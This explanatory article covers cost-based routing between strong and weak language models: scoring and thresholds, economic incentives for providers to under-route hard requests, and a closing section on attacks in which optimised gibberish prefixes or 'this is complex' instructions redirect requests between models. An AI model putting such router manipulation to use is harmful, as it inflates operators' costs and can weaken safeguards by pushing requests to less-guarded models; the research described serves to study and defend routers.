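# Cost-based model routing and the misclassification of hard requests as simple

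## What is a cost-based router, and how does it decide that a request is simple?

A model router is software that sits between the users of an AI service and the language models that answer them. For each request, it picks one model from a fixed set, called the roster, before any model starts to answer. The simplest roster has two models, a strong one and a weak one that is cheaper and less capable. Sending a request to the strong model is called escalation.

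Routers exist because a cheaper model can often answer as well as a much more expensive one. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) put the price of GPT-4 at about $24.70 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and that of the open model Mixtral 8x7B at $0.24. *Hybrid LLM* (Ding, Mallick and colleagues, 2024) found that a small Llama-2 model matched or outperformed GPT-3.5-turbo on about 20% of a mixed set of queries. A service that could identify such requests in advance would save money on them without losing quality.

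Those two systems chose between models that are now long out of date, as did the slightly older *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tried several models in turn until one gave an acceptable answer. The basic design is still current. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys a large family of successors, and *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tests commercial routers from OpenRouter, Microsoft Azure, Not Diamond and others. More elaborate routers are not reliably better. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) points to benchmark results in which several sophisticated routers failed to beat simple baselines consistently.

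### One request, one number, one comparison

Take a request from Ding and colleagues' data: "What are the benefits of having a dog in the family?" The router runs the text through a scoring function S, which turns the request x into a number S(x). In most designs a higher number means a greater expected need for the strong model. The router then compares the number with a threshold, τ. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, a study of how attackers can push the score up by adding text to a request, write the rule like this:

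- if S(x) < τ, the weak model answers;
- otherwise, the strong model answers.

The router decides only by comparing the request's score with a threshold. Ding and colleagues' score is high for easy requests rather than hard ones, but the logic is the same. In their example, the weak model was FLAN-t5 (11b) and the strong one was GPT-3.5-turbo. The weak model gives a single sentence, "A dog is good for physical activity," while the strong model lists nine numbered benefits and explains each. The user receives only one of these answers and has nothing to compare it with.

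The scoring function has to use little compute, since the expense of running it reduces the savings from routing. Ding and colleagues used a text classifier with 300 million parameters, which took 0.036 seconds per query, compared with 14.6 seconds for Llama-2 (13b) to write an answer. A small network therefore has to predict when a much larger one will give an inadequate answer, without attempting the task itself.

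### Where the score comes from

In RouteLLM, the score is the estimated probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's. Ong and colleagues built four versions of this score.

The similarity-weighted router needs no training in advance. It converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and measures how close the request is to each stored past request. It then fits a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for estimating strengths from pairwise contests, and gives more weight to contests on similar requests. The score is high if strong models mostly won on requests like this one.

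Matrix factorization comes from recommender systems, where it predicts which films a customer will like. Here it learns a vector for each model and combines it with the embedding of the request to give a predicted quality, δ(M, q), for model M on request q. The win probability is σ(δ(strong, q) − δ(weak, q)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

The other two routers process the request's words directly. One fine-tunes BERT, a small text-processing network from 2018, with a logistic regression on top. The other fine-tunes Llama 3 8B, a language model, to produce the win probability as its next token. Descriptions of the Llama router differ. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) says it predicts a grade from 1 to 5 for the weak model's answer and uses the probability of a grade below 4 as the strong model's chance of winning.

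All four learn from the same kind of evidence. Ong and colleagues started with 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Any given pair of models appeared together in fewer than 0.1% of these comparisons, so the researchers sorted the models into ten tiers and treated the top two tiers as "strong" and the third as "weak". A label therefore records that one person preferred an answer from the top two tiers to one from the third on that prompt, which doesn't show that the weak model in actual use got anything wrong.

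This matters when the traffic doesn't resemble Arena chat. Ong and colleagues measured how much of the quality gap between the two models each router recovered, averaged over a range of budgets. A random router, which picks between the models by chance at the same cost, recovers about half. Trained on Arena votes alone, the four routers scored between 0.47 and 0.52 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and between 0.44 and 0.48 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They were therefore about as good as the random router on MMLU and slightly worse on GSM8K. Adding roughly 1,500 MMLU questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data, raised the MMLU scores to between 0.57 and 0.60. Adding about 120,000 pairs of answers, graded by GPT-4 as an LLM judge for around $700, improved the GSM8K scores.

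A more direct but expensive label, called the oracle label, comes from running every training request on every model and recording the cheapest one that answers correctly. *RouteNLP* (2026) uses a similar label. It counts a model as sufficient for a request if the output meets a quality threshold set for that type of task, and the router learns to predict the cheapest sufficient model. These pass-or-fail labels agreed with human judgment 84–87% of the time.

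Oracle labels also have limitations. If every model fails a request, there is no cheapest correct model to use as the label. A label from a single run also depends partly on chance, because a model can answer the same request well once and badly the next time. To account for this, Ding and colleagues drew ten responses from each model and used the estimated probability that the small model did at least as well as the large one. With a very weak small model, however, that probability was zero for almost 90% of queries, which gave the router little to learn from.

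### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold is the operator's choice, and the operator usually starts from the bill. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, write the average cost of a request as φ·c(strong) + (1 − φ)·c(weak), where φ is the share of traffic that goes to the strong model and c is each model's cost per request. If the strong model costs 25 times as much, sending it 5% of requests makes the whole service about 11 times cheaper than using it for everything. (The formula assumes that the requests sent to each model are about equally long. If the escalated ones are much longer, most of the saving disappears.)

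So the operator chooses φ and then finds the τ that produces it. In this step, called calibration, the operator scores a sample of past requests, sorts the scores, and sets τ so that the desired share lies above it. For a half-and-half split, τ is the median score. In an example from the RouteLLM documentation, the matrix factorization router sends 50% of Chatbot Arena traffic to the strong model when the threshold is 0.11593.

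Nothing about that number carries over to other traffic or to another router. Zhang and colleagues calculated the half-and-half threshold for all four RouteLLM designs on four small sets of requests, including MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions:

| Requests used | Similarity-weighted | Matrix factorization | BERT | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.224 | 0.245 | 0.587 | 0.203 |
| GSM8K | 0.229 | 0.262 | 0.552 | 0.336 |
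| MT-Bench | 0.221 | 0.160 | 0.506 | 0.113 |
| Harmful prompts | 0.221 | 0.103 | 0.419 | 0.162 |

Suppose the matrix factorization router gives a request a score of 0.20. The strong model answers it under the MT-Bench threshold, but the weak model answers it under the GSM8K threshold, because the two thresholds were calibrated on different sets of requests. A threshold set to split requests evenly sends about fifty problems to the weak model if it is calibrated on a hundred olympiad problems, and about fifty greetings to the strong model if it is calibrated on a hundred greetings. For a router set up this way, a "simple" request is one that scores low enough relative to the calibration set to fall in the share the budget assigns to the weak model, so the term doesn't correspond to a fixed level of difficulty.

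If the traffic shifts and the operator leaves τ unchanged, the router no longer keeps to its budget. Shafran and colleagues found that a threshold calibrated on Arena chat sent about 98% of MMLU and GSM8K questions to the strong model, instead of the intended half. Using a GSM8K threshold on ordinary chat would cause the opposite error. In the figures above, the GSM8K threshold for matrix factorization is more than twice the Arena median, so more than half of chat requests would fall below it and go to the weak model.

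For the same reason, comparing two routers at the same threshold is not informative. *ReLope* (2026), which studies routing for models that take images and text, notes that routers escalate different shares of queries at the same threshold, and also compares them at escalation rates fixed in advance, such as 40% and 60%.

An operator can instead set the threshold by how much quality loss is acceptable. Ding and colleagues used 500 sample queries to find the threshold that sent the most traffic to the small model while average quality, measured by an automatic text-similarity score, fell by less than 1%. The share of queries the small model could take depended almost entirely on the pair of models. It was over 96% when the pair was two sizes of Llama-2, but about 5% when the much weaker FLAN-t5 (800m) was paired with Llama-2 (13b). This method ties the threshold to something users care about,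 but a 1% average loss can still consist of a few requests that went badly wrong.

### What counts as difficult, and what counts as a mistake

Wang and colleagues define the difficulty of a request as the share of a fixed set of models that fail it. They ran 26 models, so a request that 13 of them got wrong has a difficulty of 0.5. The measure depends on which models are in the set but not on the router, its threshold or anyone's budget, so it can serve as an outside check.

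Ding and colleagues instead call a query easy if the small model's answer is about as good as the large model's. In one of their examples, they asked two models to put a sentence about a woman who "had worked at the company for the past 3 years" into the present tense. Both replied, "She works at the company for the past 3 years." The paper presents this as a high-quality answer from both models and classes the query as easy, but the sentence is wrong (it should be "has worked"). A request that nearly every model fails is among the hardest by Wang and colleagues' measure, but Ding and colleagues' definition makes it easy because the large model does no better than the small one.

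A third option is to score difficulty and model ability separately. *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (2025) describes two routers. One predicts how hard a maths problem is and sends it to a larger model if the difficulty is above a threshold. The other predicts each model's chance of being right and picks the smallest model whose chance is high enough. Only the second router makes a prediction about the specific model that will answer.

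A router can get a request wrong in two ways. Under-routing means sending a request to the weak model when that model fails and a stronger available one would have succeeded. Sending the dog question to FLAN-t5 is an example. Over-routing means sending a request to the strong model when the weak one would have succeeded, such as using a frontier model to reformat a list of dates. The money wasted by over-routing shows up on the invoice, but an under-routed request looks the same there as one the weak model answered well. The tense question is neither kind of error, since escalating it would not have helped.

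To avoid both errors, the router has to predict from the request alone whether the weak model will fail, and a score can look sensible without predicting this. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example in which the weak model is right 90% of the time and the strong one 99%, and the router gives every request a 90% chance of success with the weak model. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, meaning they match the observed frequencies, but they are useless for routing because they don't separate one request from another. To reach 98% accuracy overall, the service would have to send about 89% of its traffic to the strong model, and would save almost nothing.

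It is unclear how much a request's text reveals about its difficulty, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. Routers can use surface features such as length, rare words and sentence structure, or a trained classifier. The dog question is short, common and plainly worded, yet the weak model did badly on it. When Wang and colleagues trained a difficulty predictor, ten times as much data did not make it better at ranking requests within an unfamiliar source. They suspect that the requests themselves reveal too little about their difficulty.

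### Looking at an answer first

A cascade avoids this by trying the weak model first and then checking its answer. Moslem and Kelleher distinguish routers, which choose a model before generation, from cascades, which escalate only if the first answer looks inadequate. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the task was to tell from news headlines which way the price of gold was moving. A small model, GPT-J, answered first, and a scoring function used the question and the answer to rate the answer's reliability. If the score was above 0.96, the cascade kept the answer. Otherwise a second cheap model, J1-L, tried, and the cascade kept its answer if it scored above 0.37. The remaining questions went to GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than using GPT-4 throughout and was 1.5% more accurate.

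The same approach works with current models on much longer tasks. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026), a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, works on a software issue for a limited time before the larger GLM-4.7 takes over. On easy tasks, the small model alone resolves 62% of issues and the large one 77%. On hard tasks, the figures are 2% and 36%, so a router that mistook every hard task for a simple one would lose at least 34 fixes per 100 hard tasks. The cascade matched the large model's overall success rate at a lower computing cost.

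A router that tries the small model first can still make both kinds of mistake. If the time limit is too short, the small model is cut off on tasks it was about to solve and the large model repeats them, which is a form of over-routing. If the small model produces a wrong answer that looks right, the check passes it and the request never reaches the large model. Every request that moves up also takes two attempts. Ding and colleagues objected to the extra computation and Ong and colleagues to the delay, so both groups chose the model in advance.

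## Who gains when a request is labelled simple?

The operator of a router chooses its threshold, so the operator's finances can influence where requests go. An operator who saves money whenever a hard request goes to the weak model has little reason to look for such mistakes. Whether there is a saving, and who keeps it, depends on how the user pays.

Economists have long studied markets in which the seller also decides what the customer needs, as a mechanic or a dentist does. *Doing Less for More* (2025), a game-theoretic study of such markets, separates overtreatment (selling unnecessary work), which corresponds to over-routing, from undertreatment (selling a cheap service that leaves the problem unsolved), which corresponds to under-routing. Both can arise in the same market, and undertreatment can get worse when the seller is better at diagnosing problems. If the analogy holds, a more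 accurate router won't necessarily help the user when its operator profits from the cheap option.

### Three ways to pay

Under a flat subscription, the user pays the same fee whatever the requests cost to answer. The provider pays for the computing, so it keeps the whole saving when a request goes to the weak model. If that model fails, the user loses time and perhaps the task, while the provider loses only if the user notices and eventually cancels. Heavy users give the provider more reason to cut costs. Caswell (2026), in *'The math doesn't work'*, reported an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which a $200 subscription gave such users thousands of dollars' worth of computing. GitHub (2026) described a similar strain on its coding assistant, Copilot, which at the time counted requests rather than tokens. A quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user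 the same, and GitHub said it had "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost".

With pay-per-token access, the user pays for each token at the rate of the model that produced it. Sending a request to the weak model now reduces the user's bill and the provider's revenue together. A provider that earns a fixed percentage on every token would rather sell the strong model's tokens. GitHub moved Copilot to this arrangement on June 1, 2026. The conflict mostly disappears if the customer runs its own router over models bought from others, because the company that saves the money also gets the bad answers. (The staff who set the cost target may still not be the ones who read them.)

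In the remaining arrangement, an application resells access to models at a price that doesn't depend on which one answers. Cursor, which makes a code editor, offers this alongside the pay-per-token version. According to Cursor's *Models & Pricing*, a request in its Cost mode draws on the customer's weekly allowance as if one of Cursor's own models had answered, whichever model serves it. In the Balance and Intelligence modes, the customer pays the list price of the model the router picked. Cursor therefore keeps any saving from a cheaper model in Cost mode and passes it on in the other two. In those two modes, it also adds a fee of $0.25 per million tokens for most outside models. The fee is the same for expensive and moderately priced outside models, so it gives Cursor no reason to favour either.

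These terms can change quickly, and Cursor's financial interest in how its router treated a hard request changed twice within about four months. In July 2026, Cursor charged a single per-token rate for Cost mode regardless of the model, which made a long answer from a cheap model especially profitable. A customer's post on Cursor's forum, *Cursor Auto Mode in 2026-Aug* (2026), quoted documentation under which all three modes were billed at the chosen model's list price. By November, the charge for Cost mode again did not depend on the model.

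An operator can also share the saving with users. According to GitHub's *Copilot CLI auto model selection routes based on task* (2026), subscribers on older annual plans get a 10% discount if they let the software choose the model. A request that would have used one unit of their allowance then uses 0.9.

### A provider and a user play a game

Providers gain most from sending hard requests to a weak model when users pay a flat subscription. Mahmood (2026) analyses this arrangement in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* as a game between one provider and one user. In his example, the user wants help proving a theorem. The provider has a weak model and a strong one (he calls them "standard" and "reasoning"), and the user can ask again after a bad answer or give up.

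Each attempt by the weak model costs the provider c1, makes the user wait for t1 and succeeds with probability p1. The strong model's values, c2, t2 and p2, are all higher. A solved task is worth V to the user. If the user gives up, the provider incurs an abandonment penalty P, the future revenue it expects to lose because a disappointed user may cancel. For example, if a subscriber is worth 100 units of future revenue and one abandoned task makes cancelling half a percentage point more likely, P is 0.5. Mahmood expresses all gains and losses, including delay, in the same unit of money.

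The game runs as follows:

1. The provider commits to a starting model and to s, the chance that it will escalate a request after the weak model fails.
2. The user, who knows this policy, chooses q, the chance of giving up after a failure.
3. The starting model makes an attempt. If it succeeds, the user receives V and the game ends.
4. If it fails, the user gives up with probability q. Otherwise the user asks again, and a request that is still with the weak model moves to the strong one with probability s. Once there, it stays there.

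The user maximises the expected value of a solution minus the total delay. The provider minimises its computing cost plus a penalty P times the chance that the user gives up. This is a Stackelberg game, in which the provider moves first and can work out how the user will respond.

Whether the user asks again depends on the net value of an attempt, Vp − t. If this is positive, asking again is worthwhile after any number of failures, because every attempt has the same chance of success.

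The provider's behaviour depends largely on cost per success. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a model needs 1/p attempts on average, so a success costs c/p on average. Tomás Hernando Kofman, chief executive of the routing company Not Diamond, said in Fortune's *why every company wants an ai model router right now* (2026) that a badly chosen small model can be expensive because it takes longer to do the same work. In the coding experiments described earlier, the large model solved eighteen times as many hard tasks as the small one, so the small model would be cheaper per success on them only if each attempt cost less than one-eighteenth as much. On the easy tasks, a discount of about 20% would be enough.

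But price gaps are often much larger than eighteenfold. In the RouteLLM comparison, GPT-4 cost about a hundred times as much per token as Mixtral. If their answers were equally long, Mixtral would cost less per success even on requests it solved one-fiftieth as often as GPT-4.

### What the provider chooses

Mahmood solves the game for every combination of positive and negative net values:

| Models worth another attempt to the user | The user's response to a failure | The provider's cheapest policy |
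|---|---|---|
| Both | Asks again until an attempt succeeds | The model with the lower cost per success, without escalation |
| Neither | Gives up | The weak model if P is at most (c2 − c1)/(p2 − p1), otherwise the strong model |
| Only the strong model | Gives up on the weak model unless the chance of escalation is at least s0 | Depends on cost per success and P (see below) |
| Only the weak model | Asks again if escalation is unlikely, gives up if it is likely | The weak model without escalation if c1/p1 is below both P and c2/p2; otherwise it varies |

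A hard request typically belongs in the third row. The weak model fails so often that waiting for it isn't worthwhile, while the strong model is worth the wait. Writing n for the net value Vp − t, the lowest chance of escalation that keeps the user from leaving is s0 = −n1/(n2/p2 − n1). The provider then has two cases to consider:

- If the strong model has the lower cost per success, the provider uses it from the start when P is above P1 = (c2/p2 − c1)/(1 − p1). Below P1, it leaves the request on the weak model and lets the user give up.
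- If the weak model has the lower cost per success, the provider always starts there. It never escalates when P is below P2 = (c1(1 − s0) + c2·s0/p2)/(p1 + (1 − p1)s0). Above P2, it escalates failures with probability s0, just enough to keep the user.

Mahmood defines the misalignment gap as the user's payoff under the policy that is best for the user, minus the user's payoff under the policy the provider chooses. For a request in the third row, the gap is zero only if the provider uses the strong model from the start. A provider whose weak model has the lower cost per success won't do that at any value of P. It may escalate some failures to avoid losing the user, but it still starts the request on the weak model.

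A gap can also appear when both models are worth using. The user's payoff from staying with one model is V − t/p, so the user wants the model with the lower delay per success, while the provider wants the one with the lower cost per success. Their interests agree only if the same model is lower on both. If neither model is worth a second attempt, the gap closes only when the provider, given P, chooses the model whose single attempt is less bad for the user.

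In the fourth row, if P is low enough, the provider's best policy is to promise escalation to a strong model that the user considers too slow. The user gives up after the first failure, so the provider never has to run the strong model.

### One hard request

Suppose a solution is worth V = 2. The weak model succeeds 10% of the time, with a delay of 0.3 and a cost of 0.05 per attempt. The strong model succeeds 60% of the time, with a delay of 0.36 and a cost of 0.6.

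An attempt by the weak model has a net value to the user of 2 × 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.1, compared with 2 × 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.84 for the strong model, so only the strong model is worth another attempt. But the weak model costs the provider less per success, at 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 compared with 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the strong model, even though it fails nine times in ten.

The user will stay with the weak model only if the chance of escalation is at least s0 = 0.1/(1.4 + 0.1) = 1/15. Putting this into the formula for P2 gives 0.1133/0.16, or about 0.71. The provider's options are:

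| Policy | Provider's cost | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model only; the user gives up after one failure | 0.05 + 0.9P | −0.10 |
| Weak model first, with 1 failure in 15 escalated; the user stays | 0.69 | −0.10 |
| Strong model from the start | 1.00 | 1.40 |

When P is below about 0.71, the provider leaves the request on the weak model and the user gives up after one failure. At P = 0.5, this policy costs the provider 0.50, half as much as using the strong model from the start, and the user loses 1.50.

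Raising P above 0.71 makes the user more likely to get a solution but does not increase their payoff. The user stays until an attempt succeeds, which takes on average about 6.25 attempts by the weak model and 0.63 by the strong one. The delay lowers the user's payoff by 2.1, while the solution adds only 2. The provider escalates just often enough that leaving is no better for the user than staying.

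The result changes if the weak model's success rate is 4% instead of 10%. Its cost per success rises to 1.25, which is more than the strong model's, and the provider uses the strong model from the start if P is above about 0.99. So a provider that is afraid of losing its user will send a request straight to the strong model if the weak model would almost never solve it, but will keep it on the weak model if that model solves such requests occasionally.

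A router could apply these rules to each request separately, as Mahmood suggests, by estimating the success rates and V from the text. But the scores described in the previous section estimate only how well the models will do, not how much the answer matters to the person asking.

### Slowing the service on purpose

A provider with a fixed subscription price can't charge more when a user makes many requests, but Mahmood proves that it can reduce its costs by making the service slower. Suppose both models are initially worth using, and P is no higher than the lower of the two costs per success. If the provider raises a model's delay t above Vp, asking that model again is no longer worthwhile. Users give up sooner, and the provider's total cost falls or stays the same.

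If the weak model in the hard-request example above starts with a delay of 0.1 instead of 0.3, each attempt has a net value of +0.1 to the user, who therefore keeps asking. That takes ten attempts on average, costs the provider 0.50 and leaves the user with a payoff of 1.00. If P is 0.2 and the provider raises the delay to 0.3, the user gives up after one failure. The provider's expected cost then falls to 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.23, and the user's payoff drops to −0.10.

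Slowing the models no longer benefits the provider once P, its cost of losing a user, exceeds the lower cost per success. Mahmood suggests that users could push P past that point by being more willing to cancel, or that providers could offer guarantees or let users choose the model.

### How far the assumptions hold

Mahmood assumes that the user knows the routing policy but accepts that real users often don't. They may see which model answered but not the chance of escalation or the success rates, so they have to act on their beliefs about them. Cursor hides even the chosen model by default. Secrecy can leave users worse off than they are in the game. In the worked example, a user who believes that the provider escalates at least 1 failure in 15 will keep asking. If the provider never escalates, the user waits through ten attempts on average and ends with a payoff of −1.00. The provider's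 cost is 0.50, which is lower than under any policy it could announce when P is above 0.5. Users would presumably notice after enough failures, but each failure takes up their time.

The assumption of fixed success rates is harder to defend for difficult requests. In the game, a weak model that has failed nine times still has a 10% chance on the tenth attempt. In practice, repeated failure suggests that the request is beyond the model. If the weak model instead solves this kind of request either on the first attempt or never, and the strong model is unchanged, a provider that wants to keep the user gains nothing from further weak attempts. When P is above 1, the provider escalates after the first failure, and the user's payoff is 1.16 instead of −0.10. When P is below 1, it still lets the user give up. Mahmood's finding that cascades are rarely the best policy therefore depends heavily on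 the assumption of fixed success rates.

Success rates can also rise, because a user who explains what went wrong gives the model more information. Mahmood recorded his own use of language models while writing the paper, and proof sketches were often useful after 2 to 10 further prompts.

There is also only one provider, and P stands in for everything competitors might do. This simplification matters most when P is high. Even then, the user in the worked example ends up with −0.10, because the only alternative is to abandon the task. A rival that sent the same request to its strong model would offer 1.40, before any difference in subscription price. Competition could close much of the gap if users could tell which service handled their hard requests better.

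Users often can't tell that an answer is wrong. Mahmood's game assumes that they notice every failure, and the provider learns of it from a follow-up prompt or a complaint. A user who accepts a plausible wrong answer doesn't follow up, complain, or leave. The provider then pays for only one cheap attempt, so its incentive to use the weak model is stronger than in Mahmood's results.

### When the provider gains from using more computing

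Pay-per-token pricing can instead encourage the provider to use more computing. In *Test-Time Compute Games*, Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) study providers that choose how much computing to use for each answer and charge users for all of it. They assume that the provider's profit rises with every increase in computing.

The paper's opening example has two providers, each charging 25% more than its costs. The first can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25, or with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1. The second can answer with 50% accuracy at a cost of $0.50, or with 95% accuracy at a cost of $10. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. The first provider's cheap mode is worth $1.40 to the user and sells for about $0.31, which leaves the user with $1.09. Its expensive mode is worth $1.80 and sells for $1.25, which leaves $0.55. The second provider's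 best offer leaves the user with less than $0.38, so the user picks the first provider either way. The first provider chooses the expensive mode because it raises its profit from about $0.06 to $0.25.

Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that this happens generally when users always pick the best offer. The provider with the most attractive service uses as much computing as it can while still beating the best offer any rival could make, so competition limits the waste but doesn't remove it.

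They also simulated a market of nine providers, each serving a different small Llama or Qwen model, on grade-school maths problems. A provider could generate up to 64 answers to a question and submit the one that a scoring model rated highest. The market settled at 16 answers per question, while an auction designed to maximise total benefit settled at 2. The highest possible total benefit was 1.19 times what the market delivered, so the market fell about 16% short. With three providers serving reasoning models, the inefficiency was about 0.6%.

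In a router, the same incentive would lead to over-routing at the user's expense, though hard requests would at least reach the strong model.

Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, compare metered and fixed pricing. They ran five model set-ups on 106 programming tasks, with either one or eight attempts per task. For the three set-ups with the necessary price data, they then calculated which number of attempts a profit-seeking supplier would choose. When the service processed one task at a time, going from one attempt to eight multiplied the user's metered bill by 7.7 to 8.7 but the computing cost by only 1.3 to 2.0. For Qwen3.8 in its non-thinking mode, with income split equally between the model company and its cloud supplier, the calculation gave eight attempts under metered pricing and one under a fixed price set at the average of the two metered bills.

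Which result is better depends on the user. In one run, the extra attempts produced 19 more correct answers and 8 more wrong ones. Feng and Stiller calculate that, for a user who lost nothing from errors or waiting, the extra attempts were worth their cost if a correct answer was worth more than about $0.10. Each dollar of harm from a wrong answer adds $0.42 to that figure. Waiting raises it much more. For someone who values an hour at $10, a correct answer would have to be worth about $30.

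Their model also splits Mahmood's single provider into a model company and a cloud company, and the contract between them can change which one wants to economise. A model company that rents computing by the hour and charges users a fixed price saves money with every attempt it avoids. If it instead gives the cloud company a share of that price and bears no computing cost, it earns the same however many attempts are made, and it is the cloud company that prefers fewer.

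### Incentives and evidence

None of these results shows that a real provider under-routes for profit. Mahmood proved results about an idealised provider, and nobody outside a company knows its value of P. Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated their markets and assumed the profit margin. Feng and Stiller measured real models but calculated the suppliers' choices rather than observing them.

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) comes a little closer to showing how agents behave. It studies an agent that privately picks both a model and a token budget for someone else's task, and derives when switching to the more expensive model pays. In simulations, learning algorithms playing both sides moved towards the strategies the theory predicts. That suggests the incentive is strong enough for software to find by trial and error, but companies that run routers may act differently because they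 also have reputations, contracts and engineers who care about quality.

The public record on Copilot can be read in more than one way. The old pricing was plainly costly for GitHub, which responded by announcing that it would charge for usage. It also stopped letting users who had run out of premium requests continue on a cheaper model. GitHub reports that, in its own evaluations, automatic model selection saved tokens with no loss of quality.

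The lack of proven cases is weak evidence that providers are honest, because some kinds of overcharging leave no evidence. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) examines a service that samples several lines of reasoning, takes the most common answer and bills for each sample. A dishonest provider can generate unnecessary samples and reorder them so that all of them appear necessary. The result is statistically identical to honest work, so even the best possible audit can't reliably detect it. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) describes a similar incentive to answer with a cheaper model than the customer paid for, which is also hard to detect from the answers alone.

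Outsiders also can't tell an honest routing mistake from a profitable one, because in both cases a hard request went to the weak model, which failed. A change in billing could help distinguish them. Suppose a company stops charging by the chosen model, as Cursor has done for one of its modes. If it leaves its router alone, the share of hard requests going to the weak model should stay the same for similar traffic. If the share rises, the most obvious explanation is that the company changed the router to save money.

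## Can the wording of a request change where it is sent?

A router scores the text of a request, and the user writes that text. Anyone who learns which words raise or lower the score can therefore influence which model answers, whatever threshold the operator has chosen. Researchers have redirected requests to the strong model on all four RouteLLM designs and, less consistently, on commercial routers. Redirecting requests to the weak model is usually harder, but on one design it worked almost every time for grade-school maths problems.

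### Who would want to

A user who pays the same price whichever model answers has a reason to want the strong one. Shafran and colleagues call this arbitrage. Suppose an application charges $5 per million tokens and routes between GPT-4 at $24.70 and Mixtral at $0.24, the prices in the RouteLLM comparison. If it sends 10% of its traffic to GPT-4, its average cost is about $2.69 and it makes a profit. If a user gets every request sent to GPT-4, the application loses $19.70 per million tokens on that user.

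Such a user may only be correcting the router's mistakes. Forcing the hard request in the previous section's example onto the strong model would have raised the user's payoff from −0.10 to 1.40, at the provider's expense. Users have little reason to try this under pay-per-token pricing, where they can usually select the strong model themselves.

An attacker may instead want to run up a company's bill. Such an attacker doesn't care about the answers, so any text that triggers escalation will do. The attack works like other attempts to exhaust a service's resources.

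It is less clear who would want to push requests down to a weaker model. Zhang and colleagues imagine a middleman who intercepts other people's requests and adds text to them before they reach the router. The middleman could do more direct damage, for example by changing the question, but the victim would be less likely to notice a worse model. Weak models also tend to refuse fewer harmful requests, so moving a request down can weaken a service's safeguards. Some of Shafran and colleagues' tests show that a user can also push a request down by accident.

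### Searching for text that raises the score

Shafran and colleagues search for a ten-token prefix that raises the router's score for any request it precedes. They start with a meaningless string. In each round, a program picks one position at random, tries a batch of other tokens there, and keeps whichever version the router scores highest. The prefix stopped improving after 58 rounds on average, and even for the slowest router the search took only about half an hour on one graphics processor. The finished prefix usually looks like gibberish.

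The researchers ran this search without any request attached, then put the resulting prefix in front of every request. The combination often scored lower than the prefix alone, but it generally scored higher than the request alone, which is all the attacker needs.

They tested the prefixes on the four RouteLLM routers with 72 open-ended questions from MT-Bench, 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 100 maths problems from GSM8K. They had calibrated each router to send about half of each kind of traffic to the strong model. The upgrade rate is the share of requests that would have gone to the weak model but went to the strong one once the prefix was there:

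| Router | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix factorization | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| BERT | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73% | 95% | 94% |

The prefixes never moved a request from the strong model to the weak one, so an attacker can add a prefix to every request without first guessing which model would have received it. The attack was least successful against the Llama router on MT-Bench, where the strong model's share of all requests still rose from 57% to 88%. For MMLU and GSM8K, the researchers placed a formatting instruction before the prefix, as an application might, so the attack doesn't require control of the whole prompt.

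The gibberish affected the routers far more than the models behind them. Some replies included a remark that part of the message was a jumble of characters, but they still answered the question.

The user's gain depends on how much better the strong model is than the weak one. Shafran and colleagues mostly used Llama-3.1-8B as the strong model and a compressed version of Mixtral as the weak one. These scored 66% and 64% on MMLU, so forcing escalation made little difference to accuracy. On GSM8K they scored 57% and 33%, and the prefix raised the routed service's accuracy on the sampled problems from 44–50% to 63–67%. With GPT-4 as the strong model, accuracy rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. If a company's two models are about equally good on its traffic, the attack costs the company money without benefiting the user.

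All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current services. The upgrade rates are less dated because these routers score requests from the text alone and apply the same threshold whichever two models they choose between. Replacing both models with newer ones would therefore not change the upgrade rates, but a newer router could behave differently.

Zhang and colleagues examined the Llama router's internal representations of about 1,100 simple requests (those that consistently scored below the threshold) and 1,100 complex ones (those consistently above it), with and without gibberish prefixes. Requests with a prefix formed a compact cluster, well away from the ordinary simple requests and closer to the complex ones. The router had apparently learned features that usually accompany complicated requests but also appear in a string of unrelated word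 fragments.

Shafran and colleagues also produced some of this effect without a search, by adding ten random tokens to each request. On MMLU, this redirected requests from the weak model to the strong one in 68% of cases with the Llama router, 49% with the similarity-weighted router, 14% with BERT, and 6% with matrix factorization.

### Asking for the strong model

A simpler method is to state in the request that it is complex and needs a high-quality answer. Shafran and colleagues tried four versions of this instruction, two of their own and two written by language models, and the results were erratic. On the similarity-weighted router, all four versions redirected every MT-Bench question bound for the weak model to the strong one, but only 4–6% of such GSM8K problems. On the BERT router, a version written by Gemini worked almost perfectly across all three benchmarks, while one written by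 GPT-4o sent 95% of the GSM8K problems bound for the strong model to the weak one.

With the matrix factorization router, no version moved any request from the weak model to the strong one. Every version sent the weak model all the GSM8K problems that would otherwise have gone to the strong model.

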